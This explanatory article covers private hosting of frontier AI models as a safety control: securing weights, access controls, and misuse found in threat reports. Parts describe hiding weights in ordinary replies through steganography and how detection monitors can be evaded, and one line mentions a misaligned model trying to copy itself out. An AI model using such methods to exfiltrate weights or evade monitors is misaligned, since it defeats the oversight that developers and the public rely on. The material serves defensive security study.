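# Private hosting of frontier AI models as a safety control, and the limits of hiding how they are served

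## What private hosting is and what it is meant to prevent

Private hosting means keeping an AI model on computers controlled by its developer or by a cloud company under contract to the developer. Outsiders send requests over the internet and receive replies, but never get a copy of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and most other companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) distribute them this way. They do so partly for commercial reasons and partly for protection, since a company that runs the model itself can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Private hosting also prevents outsiders from seeing which model is running, how it works or what other software surrounds it. This opacity usually comes with control over the model, but the two protect against different things and fail in different ways.

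### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights until it predicts the text well, then adjusts them further so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The computer turns a request into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

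Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can therefore run the model without the developer. The hardware is expensive but not prohibitively so. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. With each weight rounded to eight bits, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $200,000. At the original precision, and with room for the longest inputs, it needs twelve, which cost about $300,000. Servers and electricity are extra, though a user can also rent the processors by the hour. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish comparable figures for their own models, so running a stolen one could cost much more.

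Once a copy of a model's weights is out, the developer cannot get it back. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that models on private hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. The holder can also train the model further, for instance to remove its refusals. Taking the file off a download site does not affect the copies people already have. With a hosted model, the developer can withdraw access. Anthropic announced in notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that an earlier version, Mythos 5, had become unavailable, and later that it had restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

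### One request through a hosted service

A hosted model is only one part of the system that answers a request. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into five layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface, context assembly and output. The layers run from the developer's most valuable assets outward to the reader of the reply, and a request enters near the outer end. Suppose a bank has built a customer-service assistant on a hosted model. The bank, which pays for access, is the customer, the person typing a question is the end user, and the company running the model is the host.

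The end user asks why a card payment failed. At the context assembly layer, the bank's software puts a system prompt (the bank's standing instructions) in front of the question. It also adds documents it has retrieved, earlier messages and the results of tools such as an account search. The bank can see all of this. The end user sees only the question and may not know that a system prompt exists. The host receives the whole assembled text because the model has to process it. Zhou and colleagues note that current models have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between the bank's instructions, the user's words and the retrieved documents, which all arrive as tokens in one sequence.

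The text then reaches the interface, usually an application programming interface (API), through which one company's software sends requests to another's. A gateway checks the bank's credentials, limits the number of requests and applies the host's content policies. It then returns the reply and counts tokens for the bill. It may also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. This layer is the bank's only source of evidence about what the host served and charged for. The bank can observe the text, the token count, the response time and anything else the host chooses to return. The end user sees none of the billing or technical data.

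The inference runtime is the software behind the gateway that schedules the work. It groups the bank's request with other customers' requests, runs them on shared processors and caches intermediate results so it does not have to process the same opening text twice. The host sees and sets all of these options, but the bank and the end user notice only how quickly the reply arrives.

The runtime draws on the model supply layer, which consists of the weights, the data and training that produced them, and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that fit a model to one customer's needs). The host can inspect the weights, and the developer knows how it trained them. The bank knows the name it bought the model under. If it paid for extra training, it also knows the examples it supplied, but it does not receive the resulting weights. The end user may not even know the model's name.

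Finally, at the output layer, the bank's software displays the reply or acts on it, perhaps by unblocking the card. The end user sees the displayed text, and the bank sees both the reply and the action. The host has everything the model generated, including any reasoning trace (text the model wrote while working towards its answer) that the host withheld from the bank. The host cannot see what people do with the answer afterwards, so if it wants to prevent misuse, it has to judge from the conversation alone.

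### From internal use to open weights

Developers choose among several hosting arrangements, which differ in who can access the model and who holds a copy of it. The most restrictive is internal use only. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed such a model, called Model 2, in its August 2026 risk report, and that it outperformed Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders learn of such a model only if the developer discloses it or someone leaks its existence.

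A developer can also give only selected organisations access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 to search their software for security flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious ones, and in June the company extended the programme to about 150 further organisations. The same weights can serve both selected organisations and the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This works only because the host keeps both the weights and the safeguards. Anyone who downloaded the model could discard the safeguards outside it and try to train away the rest.

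With a public API, anyone who opens an account and pays can send requests, and the developer is normally also the host. When a cloud company resells access to the model, the cloud company is the host instead. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page for Amazon's model service Bedrock, explains that Amazon copies a developer's inference software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or replies. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may have staff review them. Anthropic requires that review as a condition of access, but Amazon does not share the material with Anthropic. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a narrower practice, in which Amazon retains traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged. Some large customers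 can obtain an exemption from retention. The developer, which knows the model best, may therefore depend on the cloud company to notice misuse, and if someone splits a project between Bedrock and the developer's own API, each company has only part of the record.

Installing a model on a customer's premises goes a step further, because the weights themselves move there. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which sits on a classified network, was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Zhou and colleagues say that deployments the customer controls or audits are common in finance, healthcare and government. They suit customers who cannot let their data leave their premises, but the developer must rely on the customer's guards and on a contract. The last option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and over which the developer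 keeps no technical control.

Evaluators use three terms for how much of a model an outsider can see, which is separate from how many outsiders have access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and observe outputs, sometimes with the reasoning trace. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or some of the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply). White-box access is full access to the system, including the activations, the gradients (which indicate how a small change in each weight would alter the output) and the ability to train the model further. Ordinary customers have black-box access, occasionally with a grey-box feature.

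A developer can in principle give evaluators extensive access to a model without giving them a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which an evaluator can run some grey-box and white-box analyses while the weights stay with the developer. Deeper access has its own risks, because log-probabilities can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

### From GPT-3 to structured access

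Before 2020, developers usually chose between publishing a model and withholding it. OpenAI tried a compromise with GPT-2 in 2019 by releasing a version with 124 million parameters first and larger versions later. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* announced a plan to release the full 1,558-million-parameter model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave reason to stop. Staging the release gave the company time to watch for harm between versions, but it could not withdraw a version it had already released.

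When OpenAI (2020) launched its API for GPT-3 in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, selling access would pay for research. Second, large models were so costly and difficult to run that an API would make them more accessible to smaller firms. Third, the company could respond to misuse, which made an API feel "inherently safer" than a release it could not adjust. Only the third reason is about safety, so companies that present private hosting as a precaution may have other reasons for it too. OpenAI later quoted both the commercial reason and the misuse reason in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was studying open weights.

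The controls in 2020 were mostly administrative. OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it, and cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Limits on access affected researchers immediately. Tens of thousands applied to the academic access programme, which started with "a very limited number" of them, in OpenAI's words.

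Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named the practice and set out a theory of it. The paper describes controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system as an alternative to open release. Under this approach, a developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. An API does the second almost automatically, since users cannot alter software they do not have.

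Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for the research organisation GovAI, used GPT-3 to illustrate the benefits of private hosting. The developer can make rules, such as OpenAI's ban on targeted political advertising, monitor use, and cut off people who break the rules. Above all, it can narrow or end access if it discovers serious harm. This softens the Collingridge dilemma, which Shevlane described as the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent.

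Shevlane also warned that private hosting can hinder safety research, because outside researchers need to study a model to learn how to make it safe, and an interface that returns only outputs limits what they can study. The summary cites useful results on truthfulness and bias from research through the GPT-3 API, but leaves open how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose before an attacker could steal it. It suggests special logins for researchers, access to earlier stages of training, and a system in which researchers submit code and receive only the results. Four years later, Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators were still often restricted to black-box access. Shevlane also noted that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and proposed that a neutral third party might take over such decisions, with governments perhaps stepping in later.

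### What counts as the key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not need to be kept secret, so that an army could lose it to the enemy without harm. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an adversary knows everything about it except the key. This is because too many people handle a design for it to stay secret for long, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it in minutes.

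Security specialists have since come to see hiding a design as a poor substitute for making it sound. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) calls the modern approach "security by transparency", but acknowledges that experts may never agree on how open each kind of system should be. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, observe that this consensus rests more on collective experience than on published evidence, and that AI companies have used the old argument for secrecy to justify closed models. Whether secrecy helps AI safeguards is still disputed, and is partly an empirical question.

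A hosted model's weights act as its main key. The passwords and other credentials that guard the weights and the customers' accounts are keys in the ordinary sense. Everything else, including the architecture, the system prompts, the filters and their thresholds, and the arrangement of the servers, is part of the design. If a host published the whole design and kept only the weights and credentials private, a thief would still have to break in, and the host could still refuse requests or close accounts. These protections come from possession, so they remain even when outsiders know the design. A filter that worked only because nobody knew which phrases triggered it would depend on opacity, and it would begin to fail as soon as people read its description.

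Model weights differ from a cryptographic key in two ways, both of which put the host at a disadvantage. First, an army that loses a key can issue a new one, which makes the lost key useless for later messages. A developer whose weights are stolen can train a better model, but the stolen one still works. Second, messages encrypted with a good cipher reveal nothing of practical use about the key, whereas a model's replies are samples of its behaviour, and a competitor can train another model on them. Keeping the weights private is therefore a real barrier to running the original model, but a much weaker barrier to imitating it.

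Possession and opacity restrain customers, thieves and competitors, but not the host, which can still see all the prompts, replies and settings. According to Zhou and colleagues, a dishonest host could use this position to read customers' data, substitute another model or misreport usage. Of the 70 studies of attacks and measurements in their survey, only six treat the host or an intermediary as the adversary.

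| Threat | What private hosting does about it | What it leaves open or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Keeps copies on a limited number of guarded machines, so a thief must break in or recruit an insider | Every extra cloud or customer site with a copy is another target, and a theft is permanent |
| Harmful requests | Lets the host refuse, filter, log and close accounts | Disguised requests can succeed; under cloud resale the developer may not see the traffic |
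| Copying through outputs | Lets the host limit volume and withhold log-probabilities and reasoning traces | Any reply can serve as training material for another model |
| Misuse by the host itself | Nothing | Worsens it: outsiders cannot easily check what the host runs, reads, bills for or uses internally |

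## Keeping the weights from being stolen

Private hosting stops theft only if every copy of the weights stays on machines that the developer can trust, and there are many copies of a frontier model. During training, the developer splits the weights across thousands of processors, and the training software regularly saves a complete set (a checkpoint) so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. To serve customers, the developer loads the finished weights onto groups of processors in each data centre it uses. Researchers who study or retrain the model need copies too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes five environments to protect: training, research, internal use, the public API and installations on other organisations' premises. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes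 still stored on researchers' own laptops.

Some of the developer's staff have permission to handle these copies. Employees of cloud companies maintain the machines that hold them, and the makers of chips and software libraries supply components that run alongside them. An intruder can take over an account or device belonging to any of these people, or steal the weights from a forgotten backup even if the developer guards its network well. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them against real systems. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also lists the model itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned model might try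 to copy itself out.

The weights of a frontier model are defensible because of their size. They run to terabytes, and few people need to read them in full. RAND pointed out that many employees, by contrast, need to know a model's architecture, and that an engineer can memorize it and leave with it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that know-how is spread across code, documents and people, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A developer should therefore expect parts of its design to leak and protect the weights most heavily.

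### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND listed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
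| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

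In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible, and believed that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore a rough scale based on expert judgement, and a company that has installed everything on the SL4 list has not shown that it can stop a state.

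In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. It reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. According to Anthropic's full report, the standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target the company specifically. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", a category covering people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's definition of SL3 does not exclude them, so the 2025 standard was narrower than SL3 with respect to the employees best placed to steal a model.

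Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap, whose goals are public but not firm commitments. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy names SL4, calls for protection against insiders, and recommends that companies guard even against their own chief executives. The SL4 recommendation is not a claim that Anthropic meets that standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still separates industry recommendations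 from the company's roadmap.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a task force that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which implies that none has reached it yet. They acknowledge contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

Outsiders can do little to check a developer's account of its own security. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk could give only a personal estimate of the laboratories' security level, because the information is not public. Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements, but the company summarises that audit itself, so the public gets no independent grade from it. Anthropic also redacts its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers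 about its current protections. All full-time employees receive the unredacted version, so the redactions may slow an outsider down, but the security of the weights cannot depend on them.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

The first protection is to keep few copies. RAND recommended gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because a developer cannot control access to a copy it has lost track of. The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on no more than the low tens, while others thought cutting the number that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

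Requiring a second person to approve access addresses the risk that one employee steals the weights or loses control of an account. Under Anthropic's system, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who steals one employee's credentials still has to deceive or recruit someone else. The rule is less useful against an intruder who has taken over a server that already holds the weights, since that intruder does not need to request access.

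Narrow software interfaces reduce the need for such requests. A researcher who wants to retrain a model or examine its activations usually does not need to read the weights file and can instead submit the job to a program that runs it and returns the result. RAND advised developers to permit only simple forms of access and to keep outside code in these programs to a minimum, since any bug in them could expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues go further and place the weights in enclaves, isolated parts of the network where only code that the developer has tested and signed can run. Such interfaces can also ease the dispute about numbers, because they let more people work with a model without being able to copy it.

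### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who gets past these barriers still has to transfer a very large file out of the developer's systems. Anthropic's 2025 protections included preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights. Unusual traffic can trigger a block, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. The work also required Anthropic to learn what data was already leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

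A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, occupies 1 terabyte. A thief who sends out 1 megabyte per second needs about 11.6 days to copy it. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes at least 100 days, which gives the security team more time to discover it.

A cap like this works for research machines and storage, which have little reason to send out so much data, but not for replies to customers. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text per token, sends out 4 TB of text daily, four times the size of the weights. The developer cannot cap these replies below the size of the weights without shutting out most of its customers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful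 to legitimate use.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict by designing their network for training and internal use, with no outside connection. Each enclave has a physical limit on bandwidth at its boundary, and staff carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted storage devices. The draft concedes that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several locations. The isolation would also cut off a public API, so a company that earns its money from one has to protect its customer-facing copies another way.

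### Checking replies for smuggled weights

An intruder who controls an inference server can hide the weights in ordinary replies, a technique called steganography, and have an accomplice collect them as a paying customer. For example, when two words fit a sentence equally well, the server can choose the first to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The replies still read fluently, and a filter that looks for long strings of numbers finds nothing.

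*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence based on how models choose words. Software generates the randomness in that choice from a starting number called a seed, so the same weights, prompt and seed should produce almost the same tokens again. In the proposed scheme, a gateway records each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate, isolated server re-runs a random sample. Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process the finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

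The two runs do not match perfectly, because computers round numbers and processors can add them in a different order on each run. A near-tie between two tokens may therefore come out differently even on an honest server. To account for this, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is, given the recorded seed and the rounding noise. If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the intruder's choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden information, which is one bit for two tokens and none when only one is acceptable. The sum over a reply is an upper limit on what could leak, whatever the encoding. In their experiments, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible outcome.

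The team tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the checker limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of reply traffic, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. If a service sends 1 TB of replies a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take at least 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that handles billions of tokens.

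The guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the intruder cannot tamper with the logs or the checking server, predict which replies the server will sample, or send data by another route, such as the timing of replies. The scheme does not stop a theft by itself, but it forces the thief either to risk detection or to copy the weights so slowly that the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

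Rinberg and colleagues left open how a company should combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method classes as dangerous. This rule raised false alarms on nearly every stream of honest traffic. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because that intruder chose tokens the model ranked highly, and the earlier method classed those only as suspicious.

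Their replacement scores whole replies and combines the evidence over time. It counts only mismatches where the expected token had a clear lead, since rounding noise rarely causes those. The score starts at 1, and after each reply the checker multiplies it by 1 + λ(*A* − *q*), where *A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a weight chosen from earlier replies only. On honest traffic the score is not expected to grow, so it has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 200. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that the estimate of *q* was too low, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The checker averages seven such scores, each with its own definition of a clear lead. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software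 resemble those the developer used for calibration.

The new test caught the intruder who lacked the seed on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can restrict the hidden data to near-ties, where mismatches are common even without an intruder. The test caught this attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but missed it on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token within the 250 replies of each trial. At that rate, an intruder controlling all trillion daily tokens in the earlier example would need about nine months to send 1 TB, but fewer than 9,000 tokens to send a 256-bit encryption key. The method therefore protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets, such as the keys used to secure the weights.

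Both papers have a co-author at Anthropic, which has started to apply the idea. The company reports that it has built a prototype that checks whether replies in production traffic come from a specific set of weights. It has also begun to cryptographically sign all of its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for the prototype, so the measured results still come from models far smaller than the ones it sells.

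### Trusted execution environments

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system can then read them from memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating a computation from the rest of the machine and from its administrators, a technique called confidential computing.

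The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software in the protected area and uses the key to sign a record of the result, called an attestation. The developer's key server checks the attestation against a list of approved software and releases the decryption key for the weights only if the software is on the list. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them inside the protected area and encrypts any data it sends from there to the rest of the machine. Developers can also offer attestations to customers as evidence of what software is running.

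In tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips, confidential computing slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip, so it is proportionally smaller when the model spends a long time calculating on each request. In mid-2024 RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND judged it too immature for production at the time.

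Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips depend on a trusted environment in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor can expose the AI chip too. Manufacturers also don't promise that their hardware will resist physical attacks, such as someone opening the server and attaching equipment to it. An attacker may also be able to combine several permitted operations into a sequence that copies the weights out. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest allowing only larger, fixed blocks of code that the developer has checked both separately and together. Even then, approved software with a bug can leak weights through its replies, so the developer also needs to monitor its output.

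### Cloud partners and customers' premises

A developer that sells its model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft gains customers and data centres, but it has to trust the administrators, technicians, suppliers and software of every company that holds a copy. An intruder needs only one of them to make a mistake. However, RAND noted that organisations gain a good deal of basic protection just by using a modern cloud provider. A small developer would struggle to guard a data centre as well as Amazon does.

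Anthropic requires outside companies that run its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. It cannot always check directly whether these controls work. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, it has no access to the accounts where its model runs. A cloud technician may have access to systems that process weights without permission to look at the weights. Such technicians could count as sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's 2025 definition, and the standard left out that group.

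Trusted execution environments let a developer place weights on another company's machine without giving its administrators a readable copy. They offer less assurance on a customer's premises, because the customer has unlimited physical access to the server and chip manufacturers exclude physical access from their guarantees. Los Alamos can protect OpenAI's model with the guards and classified network of a weapons laboratory. A bank or hospital that wants to host a model itself offers much weaker protection, and the developer may have to rely on a contract, which cannot recover stolen weights.

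### Known leaks, and what silence means

In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. Neither developer lost its model to a break-in. Both cases support the concern about copies on other organisations' machines, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a company can protect weights it never hands over.

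Unauthorised use of a hosted model differs from theft of its weights because the developer can cut off access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Claude Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks.

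The lack of publicly known thefts is decent evidence that some kinds of thief have not stolen weights. A hacktivist would probably publish them and a criminal would probably try to sell them, so news of the theft would likely spread. The lack of news is weaker evidence about intelligence services, which would have strong reason to run a stolen model secretly on their own machines. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but the public learned this only in 2013, from a *Washington Post* report on documents about the agencies.

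Reporting rules can only partly narrow this gap. Anthropic's proposed policy framework (2026) classes the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but a developer can report only the thefts it has detected. RAND warned that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

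## Controlling who uses a hosted model, and withdrawing it

Anyone who has not stolen the weights of a privately hosted model has to use it through the host, which can decide whom to admit, monitor what they do and withdraw their access. The publisher of an open-weight model can attach a licence that forbids some uses, but it will rarely learn that someone has broken it.

### From sign-up to shutdown

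A host can begin controlling who uses its model before the first request. New customers typically provide an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The host can turn away customers from particular countries by checking the card, the phone number and the network address that requests come from. It can also require more evidence for riskier work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes one example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep using Claude for tasks that attackers and defenders have in common. The publisher of an open-weight model can ask the same questions on a download form, as Meta did with LLaMA, but the form no longer controls who uses the model once one approved person passes on a copy.

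The customer then receives an API key, a secret string that its software sends with every request. The gateway uses the key to identify the account and enforce its rate limit (a maximum number of requests in a given time). Suppose an attack needs 100,000 requests and the limit is 1,000 a day. One account would take 100 days, but 100 accounts would take one day. A rate limit therefore slows a determined attacker only if the host can tell that several accounts belong to the same person.

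To do that, the host needs logs. It can look for accounts that share a payment card, device or network address, and compare what different accounts ask for. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes propagandists who reused long instruction files almost unchanged across hundreds of sessions. Such repeated text can link accounts that have nothing else in common. Logs also help the host interpret requests that are ambiguous on their own. An administrator and an intruder may both ask how to list the users on a network, but only the intruder is likely to have asked earlier how to break into it.

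Once investigators have identified an abuser, the host can ban the accounts it has linked and watch for new ones that behave the same way. If a researcher finds a way around the safeguards, the host can update the software on its own servers, and every later request will pass through the new version. The publisher of an open-weight model can also release a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. As a last resort, the host can stop serving the model.

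Customers often object to the logging these measures depend on, because their prompts may contain trade secrets or medical records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 creates real difficulties with customers, but defends it as a way to study and counter jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse). In September the company introduced a compromise for businesses, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. An automated monitor can react to a request as it arrives, but if the host keeps no record, an investigator who discovers a new kind of attack cannot search past traffic for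 earlier examples.

### What threat reports count

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. The accounts most commonly used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 560 using it to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered, but those accounts had the highest average risk scores.

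The share of accounts that the team rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. The sample does not settle the question, because the team chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail.

One of the attackers in the study was a suspected state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source hacking tools so that the agent could carry out an attack itself instead of suggesting commands to a person. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about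 as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it among those accounts. The group stood out because its agent linked the stages of an attack and decided what to do next, a pattern that becomes visible only over a long series of requests. Anthropic is developing signals to detect this pattern.

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50. A French advertising agency also used one Claude account to fill roughly 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic removed the account before the network had built a real audience. A host is well placed to catch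 propaganda early because the operators write it on the host's service before they publish it, whereas a social network usually notices it only once the posts are circulating.

The hacking cases are less reassuring, because in several of them the ban came after the damage. The Chinese-speaking operators had already retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also needed help finding some of the people misusing its models. It investigated a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

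All of these figures are minimum counts. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned, and Anthropic describes the September cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse. OpenAI's threat reports have the same limitation, since no host can list the abusers it failed to notice. To measure the share missed, testers would have to run realistic attacks from unmarked accounts and then have the host find out how many it had caught. Anthropic also found that almost none of its September cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. The stricter safeguards on these models may have worked, but attackers had also had less time to use the models, and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

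### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

Anthropic's report describes people who disguised themselves with VPNs (services that hide a user's network address), foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts. A simpler way round an identity check is to use the account of someone who has already passed it. The gateway receives only a valid API key or a session token (data that keeps a person logged in), so it cannot identify who is typing. Customers often expose keys by accident in public code, mobile apps or containers (ready-to-run software packages). Criminals search these places automatically and sell the keys they find, sometimes to unauthorised resellers of AI access.

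In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe in a month-long campaign that ran entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public containers for keys and checked which ones worked. The attacker's software then switched among the working keys, so each owner's account carried only part of the malicious traffic, mixed with the owner's normal requests. The attacker targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. They took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, including some that revealed people's political opinions.

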